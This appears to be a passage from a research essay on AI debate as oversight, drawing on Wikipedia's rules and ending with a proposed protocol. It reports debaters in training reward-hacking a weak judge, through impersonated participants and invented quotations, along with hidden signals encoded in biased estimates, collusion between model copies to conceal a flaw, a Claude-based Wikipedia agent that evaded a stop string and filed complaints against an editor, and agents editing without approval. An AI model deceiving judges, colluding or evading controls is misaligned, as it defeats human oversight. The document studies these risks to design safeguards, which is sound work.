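Some concessions in Qian's study were real. When one model objected and the other said it strongly agreed with the objection, the second model changed its answer in 55% to 100% of cases, though the sample had only 55 such cases. In one, a model switched its answer about homosexuality from "not a moral issue" to "morally acceptable" after the other model pointed out how people would ordinarily understand the question. Qian suggests that such concessions are rare because the models all start with the same information, and recommends giving them different sources or tools instead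 of telling them to disagree.

### Keeping an opponent

Debaters can cooperate without agreeing. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) compared three kinds of debate about whether a GPT-4 answer contained a mistake. In the competitive kind, each debater tried to win. In the second, they tried to reach consensus. In the collaborative kind, each was to supply evidence the other had missed and accept the other's correct points, but the judge still saw where they disagreed.

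Competitive debaters misread the task's requirements in their own favour and made overconfident claims. Debaters seeking consensus often repeated each other, and a strong model would drop a correct judgement to agree with a weaker one. The researchers scored each method on a 100-point scale that gives more weight to finding mistakes than to avoiding false alarms. Over ten runs with four pairs of models, collaboration scored 12 to 37 points higher than competition but only 1 to 3 points higher than consensus-seeking.

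These results are weaker evidence against competitive debate than they appear. The judge was the same model as one of the debaters, so the experiment did not test whether a weak judge can supervise stronger models. The collaborative debaters also had to look for flaws in their own claims and state their confidence, which may account for some of the gain. Chen and colleagues offer a proof that collaboration is at least as good as competition, but it compares the best outcome of collaborative play with the worst outcome of competitive play.

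*TRACE* (2026), a proposed scheme for making AI agents' decisions easier to audit, argues for a mandatory opponent. Its critic is judged by the faults it finds, not by whether it reaches agreement, because panels of copies of one model tend to agree too soon. Even an agreed verdict is treated as a proposal that must pass a separate check. To save money, the scheme holds a debate only when the stakes and warning signs justify one.

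A debate can require a critic without requiring it to dispute answers it thinks are right. Elasky and colleagues left their critics free to agree, and both debaters could win. When the critics made mistakes, they mostly approved wrong answers and rarely invented objections, so they needed to check answers more carefully. On the programming tasks, the judge did worse with a second independent adviser in place of the critic than it did with debate, so the benefit of debate did not come only from having an extra opinion.

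The best case for concessions is therefore that a debater should be free to give up a bad argument, and even its answer, as long as a critic still has the job of attacking whatever the two sides agree on. The critic could be a fresh copy of the model that took no part in the discussion, though it might share the debaters' blind spots. Nobody has tested whether such a critic would catch agreement traps. In every trap that Jiang and colleagues recorded, one of the two models had started with the right answer, so a critic that read the whole discussion would at least have seen it.

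## Who should judge, and can a model enforce the rules?

A critic that finds real mistakes is useful only if the judge listens to it. In most debate experiments, one person or model reads the exchange and picks the answer that seems true. On Wikipedia, the editor who closes a discussion instead reports which arguments hold up under the site's policies. An AI debate could use either kind of judge, but the two need different knowledge and make different mistakes.

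### Picking an answer or weighing the arguments

Suppose two debaters disagree about whether a bridge design is safe. One cites a load calculation, and the other cites a report on a similar bridge that collapsed. A judge who has to pick the true answer needs to know enough engineering to decide whether the calculation matters more than the collapse, and may rely on what they already believe about such bridges. A closer would check whether anyone has found an error in the calculation, whether the report supports what the debater says about it, and whether the debater answered the objection that the two bridges differ. The closer has to know the rules and check the evidence, but does not need an opinion on whether the design is safe.

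A closer who does all this correctly can still reach the wrong answer, because the debater who is right may argue badly. A judge who knew the subject might do better, but supervisors can't count on having one. *Confirmation Bias* (2026), a reanalysis of earlier oversight experiments, found that people probably did well partly because they knew things the models did not. That advantage shrinks as models improve.

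Unlike most experimental judges, a closer can also reject both cases. This is useful because a debater can show that an opponent's statement is false without showing that their own answer is right. But a debater with a weak case could try to confuse the debate to get a draw instead of a loss.

No published experiment appears to have given the same debates to both kinds of decider. Almost all the evidence on human and model judges comes from people and models asked to pick the answer.

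### How people judged debates between copies of Claude

Carro and colleagues collected 507 human judgments for their October 2026 study. They chose ten scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft and nuclear fusion, and wrote ten narrower questions about each. Every question had a true statement and a false one of similar length and detail. For one question, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market. The false one was that the country had funded exploratory research and then concluded that such flights were not viable. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed will tend to choose the false statement.

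Each participant judged only one exchange. They picked a statement and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5, and then answered again. The researchers balanced right and wrong starting beliefs in each condition because a group that mostly knew the truth would have looked accurate whatever the debaters did.

After debate, the number of correct answers rose from 38 out of 92 (41.3%) to 53 (57.6%). Debate therefore corrected more people than it misled, and the improvement was statistically significant. But the final score is not clearly better than chance, because 92 people tossing coins would get at least 53 right about 9% of the time. Consultancy made judges more confident without making them more accurate.

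Another group read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was also not significantly better than chance. The score is therefore at most weak evidence that judges learned about the topic rather than just memorising the winning statement.

Judgments made with high confidence after the debate were more often correct. Among people who had read a debate, including those who later discussed it in groups, 61.3% of judgments were correct. For judgments with a confidence of at least 75, the figure was 74.0%. Raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy only to 75.0% and left 27.6% of the judgments. A supervisor who acted only on those judgments would still be wrong a quarter of the time and would need another method for most questions.

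The researchers wrote the statements from reliable sources, but no experts checked them. The questions also required specialised knowledge rather than long chains of reasoning, so the results may not carry over to debates about a complicated program or proof.

### Model judges

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to models. Most started far ahead of the human judges, probably because the relevant facts were in their training data:

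| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Among the models in the table, only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. A model that already knows the answer has little to learn from a debate, so this was not a good test of whether debate can correct a model. In other versions, the researchers told each model to hold a right or wrong belief about the topic. When told to hold the wrong belief, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13.1% of the time before reading the debate and 8.1% after. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 50.3% to 60.1% across both kinds of belief. But the researchers also told the models to change their minds if the debate gave strong reasons,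 so the results may partly show which instruction each model prioritized.

Model judges in other experiments have tended to err by approving wrong answers. Elasky and colleagues found that such approvals made up at least 70% of the judge's errors in 14 of 20 experimental conditions. A longer debate may help a weak judge. In the training experiments in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, letting the first model reply to its critic made a weakened judge nearly as accurate as a stronger judge that saw no reply. But Elasky and colleagues found almost no benefit from rebuttals, so the value of another round probably depends on the judge and the task.

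### Juries and voting

Several judges can be more accurate than one if each is right more often than not and they make their mistakes independently. If each judge is right 60% of the time, a majority of three will be right 65% of the time and a majority of seven 71%. But if each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of seven will be right only 29% of the time.

Carro and colleagues combined their human judges' verdicts into group votes. A simple majority was right 43.1% of the time before debate and 62.5% after. When they weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, the group was right 45.8% of the time before debate and 65.3% after, the best human result in the study. The two methods differed by only two groups out of 72, so weighting by confidence may not have made any real difference.

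Discussion didn't help accuracy. In another condition, people read a debate and then talked it over in small groups for three to ten minutes, with a neutral coordinator. Their individual accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. When people deliberated with two models, their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be due to chance.

Panels of models did worse when they had to agree. The researchers formed panels from three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and instructed either one or two of them to hold the right belief. Independent voting after the debate produced no significant gain. Making the panel talk until it reached consensus reduced accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

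The reason is that outnumbered judges switched sides more often when they were right than when they were wrong, even though they had been more confident when right. Judges in the minority switched from the right answer to the majority's wrong one 25.8% of the time, and from a wrong answer to the majority's right one 17.7% of the time. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. The difference in switching rates was not significant once the researchers allowed for confidence on both sides.

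Panels that mixed different models showed the opposite pattern. In mixed panels of seven, judges in the minority gave way 11.1% of the time when they were correct and 27.8% of the time when they were incorrect. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. These panels also gave each judge an invented demographic background, so the study can't show whether the different models or the different backgrounds made discussion useful.

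Different models can make the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) tested every three-judge panel from a pool of five small models marking answers right or wrong. The best panel scored 89.61%, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge, because the top judges mostly failed on the same answers. Discussion made the judges less accurate than the best participant alone.

For AI debate, this favours collecting each judge's verdict separately before any discussion, or not allowing discussion at all. Wikipedia's closers can also protect a correct minority by siding with one editor who has good sources against ten who do not. A vote among judges can do that only if most of them recognise the better argument.

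### Mistakes that all the judges make

Voting cannot remove an error that every judge shares. If most people misunderstand a kind of statistic, adding more of them to a jury makes a wrong verdict more likely. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list biased judgement, limited attention and limited expertise among the main obstacles to human supervision.

*Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols*, a related 2026 paper by Voudouris, Witte and Akata, applies this concern to debates that break a question into smaller ones. According to Carro and colleagues, it shows that judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argues that diverse juries might reduce the risk. The experiments on panels give that proposal some support, but they used fixed statements rather than debaters searching for ways to fool the jury.

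*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute, explains why even rare human errors could matter. Suppose people answer 99% of ordinary questions correctly. Trained debaters could still steer their arguments towards the other 1%, so that most of the questions reaching the judge are ones people get wrong. A low error rate on ordinary questions would then be a poor guide to how often judges err in debates.

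As a partial remedy, the post suggests letting the opponent overrule the judge on some questions, as long as those make up no more than, say, 1% of the questions people normally face. An argument wins only if it still works after the opponent has reversed the judge's answers to those questions. A saved copy of the opponent decides which answers to reject, to stop the opponent from reversing whatever is convenient in the current debate. Sampling questions shows whether the copy rejects too many answers.

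One reader of the post objected that this might give the opponent too much power. The questions relevant to one bridge's safety are a tiny fraction of the questions people face, so an opponent that knew the topic in advance might be able to reverse the answer to every question about the bridge. Also, nobody can directly measure how often people are wrong about questions with no answer key. A reply suggested using larger teams of experts as a check, or raising the limit until the method stops producing useful work and then lowering it a little. The second option would base the limit on what keeps the method useful, not on what is known to be safe.

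A closer's rules can also cause shared errors, for instance by favouring sources that are wrong. A supervisor should therefore test the rules on questions with known answers, as well as checking whether closers apply them consistently.

### Can a model apply the neutrality policy?

People can't moderate every exchange if there are millions of debates, so a model may have to enforce some of the rules. The most direct evidence on whether it can comes from attempts to have models apply Wikipedia's neutrality policy.

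Ashkinaze and colleagues gave GPT-4, ChatGPT 3.5 and Mistral-Medium 300 versions of Wikipedia text. Half were edits that a Wikipedia editor had considered biased, and half were the editors' corrections. On average, the models classified 55% to 61% of them correctly, while guessing would score 50%. Providing Wikipedia's full neutrality policy or ten worked examples made no significant difference. Without examples, ChatGPT 3.5 called 83% of the text biased. Mistral-Medium made the opposite error and called text neutral too often.

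GPT-4 was better at rewriting biased text. It removed 79% of the words that editors had removed, but it also made many changes they had not. People recruited online more often rated its versions as more neutral than the editors', which shows that a rewrite can please the public without following the community's rule. A moderator that edits this way might rewrite an argument when it only needed to remove one loaded word.

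Those models are long out of date. Sun, Xu and Li (2026), in *Beyond Similarity*, tested newer ones on 107 sentences that editors had discussed at Wikipedia's neutrality noticeboard. They broke the neutrality policy into more than a hundred rules, each with a condition and an action. For every sentence, one step asked which conditions it met, and the next rewrote the sentence using only the matching actions:

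| Instructions | DeepSeek-V4 fixed the problem | Qwen3-30B fixed the problem |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | 32.7% | 6.5% |
| Every rule | 63.5% | 62.6% |
| Only the matching rules | 68.2% | 64.5% |

Written rules helped these models a lot. Selecting the right ones helped DeepSeek-V4 with only about five more sentences, but it also cut the average number of rules from 131 to 21, which would make a moderator's decisions easier to check. A model scored the results, but two people who checked 40 cases ranked the methods in the same order. Editors had already flagged every sentence, so the test did not show whether the models could find bias on their own. The models also left about a third of the problems unfixed.

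It is easier for a model to judge consistently than accurately. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), models rated encyclopedia articles using a definition of neutrality based on Wikipedia's. When researchers reworded the instructions, 86% of the ratings were unchanged and only about 4% flipped between positive and negative. But the paper notes that most leading models lean left of centre politically, so a model acting as moderator could give the same wrong ruling every time.

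A model that acts as a closer also has to recognise when neither side has won. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on questions that divide people, including moral dilemmas, unsolved scientific questions and matters of taste. The models often gave neutral answers when asked directly. When they compared two opposing answers, or judged a debate between them, they usually picked a side, even though the instructions allowed a tie. They tended to answer "no" to scientific questions with mixed evidence, such as whether cranberry juice helps prevent urinary infections.

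Radharapu and colleagues also report that judges kept their initial stance whichever models were debating. Their evidence is that each judge declared ties about equally often with different debaters, which does not show that it kept choosing the same side. Still, a model that seldom declares a tie would make a poor closer. The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so anyone considering a current model for this job should first run a similar test on it.

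Researchers have also trained models on closers' decisions. *Wikipedia is Not a Dictionary, Delete!* (2025) used deletion discussions in three languages to predict whether each page was kept or deleted. Predicting the outcome is only part of a closer's job, and a model could do it fairly well by counting the comments on each side, which closers are not supposed to do. A better test would use discussions in which the majority had the weaker argument.

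### Which rulings to give a model

Neutrality on Wikipedia has two parts, tone and due weight. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (Johnson, Liou and colleagues, 2025) describes due weight as often much harder to assess. A moderator can usually find a loaded word by reading the sentence, but to judge whether a debater has given a minority view too much space, it has to know the rest of the literature. An edit that looks one-sided may improve the balance of a whole article, and an argument that looks one-sided can do the same for a debate.

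The rules that a debate might borrow from Wikipedia therefore need different moderators:

| Question for the moderator | Who could answer it |
|---|---|
| Is the statement too long? Does the quotation appear in the source? | An ordinary program |
| Does the passage support the whole claim? Is the wording loaded? | A model, with people checking a sample |
| Is the source reliable on this point? Does the debater's account give each view due weight? | People, or a judge who has heard both debaters argue the point |

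What a program can check depends partly on what records are available. If a public register lists every trial of a treatment, a program can count how many trials a debater left out, but it can't decide how much weight each one should get.

A moderator's powers should depend on how reliable its rulings are. A program can safely delete a quotation that does not appear in the cited source. If a model thinks that a passage supports only half of a claim, it should flag the problem and leave the claim in place, because the model may be wrong. If it deleted a good objection, the judge would never see that objection, which could decide the debate.

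### Who reviews the moderator?

AI debaters could appeal against rulings, as Wikipedia's editors can appeal against the decision that closes a discussion. But if failed appeals carried no penalty, a debater would appeal against every ruling. The supervisor could penalise failed appeals and require debaters to name, in each appeal, one ruling and the rule it broke.

Appeals will not reveal an error that both debaters accept. Such errors are likely if the moderator is a copy of the same model as the debaters, since it may share their blind spots. People should therefore check a random sample of rulings, including ones that nobody disputed. If they check 300 and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that the moderator is wrong less than 1% of the time. They should draw the sample from the system's actual debates and repeat the check after further training, because the debaters may have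 moved towards questions that the moderator handles badly.

Wikipedia's editors have some experience reviewing models. In *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025), editors who used models described themselves as gatekeepers and often revised the output heavily to fit the site's policies. *Collective Meaning Cascades but Strange Ducks Swim Upstream* (Halfaker, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) describes a more organised review, in which editors of Dutch Wikipedia helped develop a model that rates articles' quality. They began with a crude scale that defined the middle grade partly by article length. The developers posted the model's ratings of 100 articles, and editors commented on the ones they thought were wrong. Some comments exposed faults in the model, such as its failure to detect the summary boxes at the top of articles. Others exposed faults in the scale, which the editors then rewrote.

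The editors then rated another 100 articles themselves, with three people per article, and disagreed about 56 of them. This was partly because some editors very strictly applied a rule that every article above the lowest class needed at least one source. After discussing it, they moved the requirement up a class and relaxed the definition of a source. If the people who check a debate's moderator disagree this often, they will need to clarify the rule before they can tell whether the model is breaking it.

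## Can conduct rules restrain debaters with other aims?

Even a correct ruling from a moderator only helps if it changes how debaters behave. Wikipedia's conduct rules rely on most editors meaning well, caring what other editors think of them, and wanting to keep the right to edit. Designers of AI debates can't assume that a model has any of these motives, but they do control its rewards, the records of its past debates and the software it runs on.

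### What takes the place of good faith, reputation and bans

Assuming good faith makes sense on Wikipedia partly because a false accusation can drive away a volunteer. A false accusation will not make a model leave a debate, so a supervisor can treat every statement as possibly dishonest and lose only the time it takes to check.

A model usually starts each debate with no memory of the last one, but the supervisor can keep a record of its conduct. The record might show that 4% of the model's quotations in the last 1,000 debates did not support its claims, which would help a judge decide how much to trust the next quotation. Further training could make the record out of date, since the model may then behave differently.

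Removing a debater from one debate does not prevent the same behavior in the next if a copy with the same habits takes part. The developers could retire the model, but a replacement trained the same way would probably behave similarly. During training, a penalty such as a lower score can directly change the model's habits, which a Wikipedia ban does not do to an editor. After training, a penalty does not change the model's habits unless the developers train it again.

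### How Wikipedia's editors have treated AI agents

Wikipedia's editors have already had to apply their rules to AI systems. According to Wikipedia's page on artificial intelligence, a request for comment in December 2024 let closers discount or hide obviously AI-generated comments. The resulting guideline, quoted in *The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence* (Bjork-James, 2026), exempts comments that a model merely refined. In 2025 editors also agreed to delete new articles without discussion if they showed clear signs that no person had reviewed a model's output, such as references that could not plausibly exist.

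Under these rules, whether a person vouches for the text matters more than whether the text is right. Bjork-James describes an editor who had GPT-5 look for errors in Wikipedia's featured article each day. Over a month it suggested 56 possible errors, and the editor confirmed 38. In a debate between two models, no participant is a person who can vouch for the text, so a judge who discounted AI-generated comments would have to discount the whole debate.

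In March 2026 editors dealt with an agent that appeared to edit on its own, using the account TomWikiAssist. Its articles included one on scalable oversight, according to 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes the case in detail. Editors who review new articles recognised the writing as AI-generated, and the account then disclosed that it was an agent built with Anthropic's Claude. One editor posted a string of characters meant to make Claude-based systems stop, and another blocked the account.

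Several days later the agent answered a question on its talk page, and the same string failed to stop it. The agent posted a complaint accusing an editor of incivility and harassment, and asked uninvolved editors to consider filing it formally. It then also lost access to its talk page. Gizmodo reports that the agent, on its blog, called the block itself fair because it had not applied for approval.

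A debater could use conduct rules in the same way to draw the judge's attention away from a weak argument. Writing a complaint takes a model almost no effort, while people have to spend time answering it. But some editors suspected that the agent was really a person pretending to be one, so the case is weak evidence of what models do without prompting.

It was also unclear whom to hold responsible. *The Interrogation* (2026), a post on the agent's blog, argues that Wikipedia's talk pages and block appeals assume someone "who persists across sessions". According to the post, the operator set a direction and the agent made the specific choices. The editor the agent had accused found evidence that the operator had changed the agent's code between the two attempts to stop it. Wikipedia's editors could not prevent such changes, but the supervisor of an AI debate can control the debaters' code.

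The agent's disclosure helped the editors, and they then blocked the agent, so other agents could have a reason to hide what they are. According to The Wikipedian, on 19 March editors reported a second suspected agent, which disguised its internet address and ignored warnings. They blocked that account too.

An agent may also break Wikipedia's rules for reasons unrelated to the articles. In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation reported unapproved edits by agents it believed OpenAI had operated. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, explains that Wikipedia allows disclosed bots that editors approve, and that these agents had not followed the rules. Some of their edits tried to use a citation tool to fetch data from other websites. None appeared on pages that general readers would see, according to the statement quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026).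 Rules about civility or neutrality could not have prevented this use of the tool, but limits on what it could fetch might have.

### A debater rewarded for winning

Training may reward a debater for misleading a judge, even if the debater has no hidden agenda. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published by Google DeepMind researchers in August 2026, tracked this process during training. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model's verdicts provide the reward.

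The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether each final answer was correct. The judge itself received no training. The researchers had an answer key but, in the main experiments, used it only to measure results. They compared three formats:

- **One turn:** a solver presents a solution.
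- **Two turns:** a critic then responds to the solution, within a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words.
- **Three turns:** the solver also replies to the critic.

The same model played both solver and critic. The judge gave eight separate verdicts on each exchange. If six favoured the solver, the solver scored 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

With one turn, the judge's verdicts became steadily less reliable. The solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it learned to persuade the judge instead of solving the problems. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text posing as another participant, much like a sockpuppet on Wikipedia. The judge also became less thorough, and its written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

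With two turns, the judge stayed reliable for much longer:

| Source of the reward | Solver's peak accuracy on new problems | Judge's reliability during training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, one turn | 72.6% | Fell steadily |
| Judge, two turns | 74.7% | Stayed stable for much longer |
| Answer key | 77.3% | No model judge |

The critic raised peak accuracy by only two points, but the solver also stayed near its peak as training continued. This stability matters because developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy starts to fall, so they won't know when to stop training.

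Instructions about conduct had little lasting effect on the critic. In most runs, the researchers told it that its first duty was to the truth and that it should confirm correct solutions. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. It learned the same behaviour when they told it to attack the solution. In both cases it scored only when the judge ruled against the solver, and this reward outweighed the instructions.

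The reward could also override bad instructions. When the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, it learned to ignore the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as before, apparently because it could win more easily by solving the problem than by defending a wrong answer.

This worked less well for the critic when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. A critic told to mislead this judge kept inventing errors throughout training, and the judge kept believing it. Even without those instructions, the critic learned to bluff and make up quotations in the two-turn format. A program that compared each quotation with the original text could have caught the invented ones.

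The weaker judge was most reliable with three turns and least reliable with one, so the solver's reply partly made up for the judge's weakness. The extra turn did not help the ordinary judge. The solver learned to write uncivil replies, with capital letters and accusations, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics.

The word limit worked better than the instruction to be honest, probably because a program can measure every violation and the critic loses points for each one. But the limit also kept the critic from fully explaining subtle errors. Requiring the solver to set out its work in short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy and made accuracy fall faster afterward.

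Tricks that work on a judge may transfer to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. When the researchers trained models on only a fifth of the problems, gains in persuading the judge carried over to new problems better than gains in solving them. The researchers suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every question, while the mathematics differs. Debaters that learn to exploit a loophole in a debate's rules could therefore exploit it on subjects where nobody has tested them.

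The results come from a few training runs on problems with a definite final answer. The paper also discusses a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which solvers became more accurate but critics learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. Adding a critic therefore does not guarantee a reliable judge.

### A debater with a hidden preference

Some debaters may want something besides a win. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) argue in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can be honest about the claim under debate and still influence what else the judge learns. If a bridge is unsafe and a debater has to prove it, the debater could choose evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage. The judge would reach the right verdict about safety but might also blame the maintenance crew, though nobody had debated who was at fault. The opponent would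 have little reason to object, because the cause does not affect who wins.

Holland and colleagues describe a debater with a hidden aim as maximising Φ + λΨ, where Φ (phi) is its success at the debate, Ψ (psi) is its success at the hidden aim, and λ (lambda) is the weight it gives that aim. When several arguments would win equally well, it can choose the one that best serves its hidden aim.

The proof uses a protocol in which one debater states a probability for each step of a long computation. The other can challenge any step, and the judge settles the challenge by sampling. Since samples are inexact, the judge has to tolerate small errors, and a debater can use that tolerance to send a signal.

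Suppose a debater makes 10,000 estimates whose true value is 50%. It reports 51% each time if the maintenance was neglected and 49% if it wasn't. The protocol draws a yes or no from each estimate, so the record will have about 5,100 yeses in the first case and 4,900 in the second. Random variation is only about 50 either way, so a reader who counts the yeses can tell which case is true about 98% of the time. The actual protocol allows only much smaller errors. Its theorem guarantees that biases up to a certain size will barely affect the result, and even at that size, a signal this clear would take almost six million steps.

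A penalty for inaccurate estimates might not stop this, because the debater could value its hidden aim more than avoiding the penalty. Holland and colleagues propose letting the opponent also challenge the average error over many steps. Checking 100 steps together can reveal a bias ten times smaller than checking one step can. With this rule, an unbiased debater with a true claim wins at least 60% of the time, and a debater whose bias is large enough for the check to detect wins at most one debate in 150. Smaller biases still go undetected, and the judge has to do more work. Wikipedia's editors face the same trade-off with civil POV pushing, which they can detect only by looking at many edits together.

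The theory measures how much information the record contains, not what a judge comes to believe, and nobody tested it on models. Still, the bridge example requires only choosing between true pieces of evidence, which any debater has to do. Wikipedia's ban on original research addresses a similar problem by forbidding editors to arrange true statements so that they imply a conclusion not found in any source. The judge of an AI debate could list any conclusions that go beyond the question and treat them as untested.

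### Two copies of one model

Two copies of a model could coordinate against the judge, much as one editor can argue through two accounts. Administrators look for these sockpuppets partly by comparing writing habits, but that won't help with copies of a model, which are bound to write alike. The copies might also arrive at the same plan without exchanging a message, while two people would have to agree on one.

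Scoring removes one reason for debaters to coordinate. In the DeepMind experiment, the two verdict scores always added up to one, so the copies could not both gain from the verdict. They could still both gain from coordinating if they shared an aim that the score did not cover. For example, if both wanted the judge to approve a program with a certain security flaw, the critic could attack the program's layout and speed without mentioning the flaw, and the judge would see what looked like a vigorous debate. The experiment did not test for this. Such coordination would differ from an agreement trap, in which both debaters are honestly mistaken.

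Penalties can give debaters a reason not to report each other's violations. Suppose each debater breaks a rule and would lose half a win if the other reported it. If both report, their combined score falls from one win to zero, and if neither does, it stays at one. The supervisor can remove this incentive by giving the opponent whatever the offender loses. But that would also reward false accusations, so the supervisor must penalize those too.

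The supervisor should also remove any private channel, such as a shared file. The Wikimedia Foundation found that some agents, also likely OpenAI's, had left notes about their tasks in a public note-taking tool. Greig reports that the notes did not seem to lead to coordination.

Researchers could test for collusion by planting known errors in solutions and checking whether a critic reports fewer of them when it faces its own copy. If it reports 90 of 100 errors when facing a different model but only 60 of the same 100 when facing its copy, shared blind spots could not explain the difference. The critic may be colluding, or it may find its copy's explanations more convincing.

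Using a different model as the critic would make it harder for the critic and solver to coordinate, but wouldn't necessarily improve the debate. In the DeepMind researchers' preliminary experiments, using an untrained critic worked no better than using none. A critic from another model would probably have to be trained alongside the solver, which would take more memory.

### How large should a penalty be?

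Suppose that breaking a rule raises a debater's chance of winning by 0.2, and the moderator catches 30% of violations. A debater caught doing this keeps the result but loses P wins as a penalty. Breaking the rule then gains 0.2 wins on average and loses 0.3 × P, so to deter violations, P has to exceed 0.2 ÷ 0.3, or about 0.67. If catching a violation also cancels its advantage, the average gain falls to 0.14 and P only has to exceed about 0.47.

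The moderator will also accuse some debaters falsely, which weakens the penalty's effect because obeying the rule no longer guarantees avoiding it. If the moderator penalises 30% of violators and a share f of honest debaters, and violators keep their advantage, the penalty has to exceed 0.2 ÷ (0.3 − f):

| Honest debaters penalised | Penalty must exceed | Average cost to an honest debater at that penalty |
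|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.67 wins | 0 |
| 5% | 0.80 wins | 0.04 wins |
| 10% | 1.00 win | 0.10 wins |
| 20% | 2.00 wins | 0.40 wins |

Falsely accusing even 5% of honest debaters is a problem if violations are rare. If 50 debaters out of 1,000 break the rule, the moderator will penalise 15 of them and about 48 honest ones. Training may then discourage honest behaviour that resembles a violation. For instance, if a program often mistakes genuine quotations for invented ones, debaters may learn to stop quoting. Large penalties therefore suit only rules that the moderator can apply with very few false accusations. For other suspected violations, a warning to the judge would do less damage.

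Penalties may also train debaters to hide violations. Suppose a violation gains a debater 0.2 of a win on average before penalties, the penalty is one win, and there are no false accusations. If the moderator catches the violation 30% of the time, the debater loses 0.1 of a win on average (0.2 − 0.3). If the debater finds a subtler version that the moderator catches only 10% of the time, it gains 0.1 (0.2 − 0.1). Training would discourage the obvious version and reinforce the subtle one. The moderator would report fewer violations, and the supervisor might wrongly conclude that the debater had become more honest.

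A larger penalty helps only up to a point. It would have to exceed two wins to deter the subtler version, and 20 wins to deter a version that the moderator catches 1% of the time. Better detection allows smaller penalties. A program can catch every breach of a word limit, so in this example any penalty above 0.2 wins would be enough to deter one.

The supervisor could also set penalties so that a debater loses less by admitting a violation than by hiding it. If the judge disregards the offending passage and the debater loses only 0.05 for admitting it, that is less than the average loss of 0.1 from the obvious violation. But the debater would still do better by hiding the subtler violation than by admitting it, so this would not work without good detection.

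Some checks should stay out of training. People could examine a sample of debates closely and use what they find only to decide whether to trust the model. If developers trained the model further with a new penalty for each problem they found, it could learn to evade that check too.

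## What would a debate protocol built on these rules look like?

The protocol below is an original design that combines Wikipedia's rules with ideas from the debate experiments. Nobody has tested it as a whole. In the table, "tested" means an experiment compared AI debates with and without the rule, and "partly" means an experiment used something similar but did not isolate its effect.

| Wikipedia rule | Debate rule | What it should prevent | Tested with AI? |
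|---|---|---|---|
| No canvassing or sockpuppets | Each debater answers before seeing the other's answer | One debater copying the other | Partly |
| Verifiability | Every factual claim comes with support that the judge can check | Invented evidence | Tested, for quotations only |
| No original research | Debaters may draw new conclusions but must label them | Guesses that look like sourced facts | Untested |
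| Due weight | Debaters disclose important contrary evidence | Accurate but misleading citations | Untested |
| Burden of proof | A specific challenge obliges the other debater to repair or withdraw a claim | Vague objections and evasive replies | Partly |
| Discussion before outside help | The debaters write down the crux together | Long arguments about side issues | Partly |
| Compromise | A debater may concede if it gives reasons | Arguments for an answer that has already failed | Partly |
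| Third opinions and requests for comment | An outside challenger attacks any agreement | Agreement traps | Untested |
| Separate handling of content and conduct | A moderator checks conduct separately | Accusations that distract the judge | Untested |
| Closing by strength of argument | The judge writes a reasoned decision, which may be "unresolved" | Forced guesses | Partly |

### The steps

1. Each debater answers the question separately, estimates the probability that its answer is right and lists up to five supporting claims.
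2. For each claim, the debater supplies a quotation, a calculation or a test, or labels the claim as its own inference. A program deletes any quotation that does not match its source. Debaters must also quote anything in the same source that seriously weakens the claim, and say if most other sources disagree.
3. Each debater may challenge up to three of the other's claims. A challenge names one claim and one specific fault, with evidence. The other debater must then repair the claim, withdraw it or show that the challenge is mistaken.
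4. The debaters agree on one sentence stating the crux, and each says what evidence would change its answer. If they can't agree on a sentence, the judge sees both versions.
5. Either debater may concede a claim or its whole answer, but has to name the evidence that led to the change.
6. If both debaters support the same answer, whether from the start or after a concession, a model that took no part in the debate makes the best case against it. The debaters may reply once.
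7. A moderator checks whether anyone broke the rules. The judge sees the moderator's findings only after deciding the question.
8. The judge chooses an answer or "unresolved", and lists the claims that mattered and the outcome of each challenge. Even if the decision is "unresolved", the judge gives a probability for each answer.

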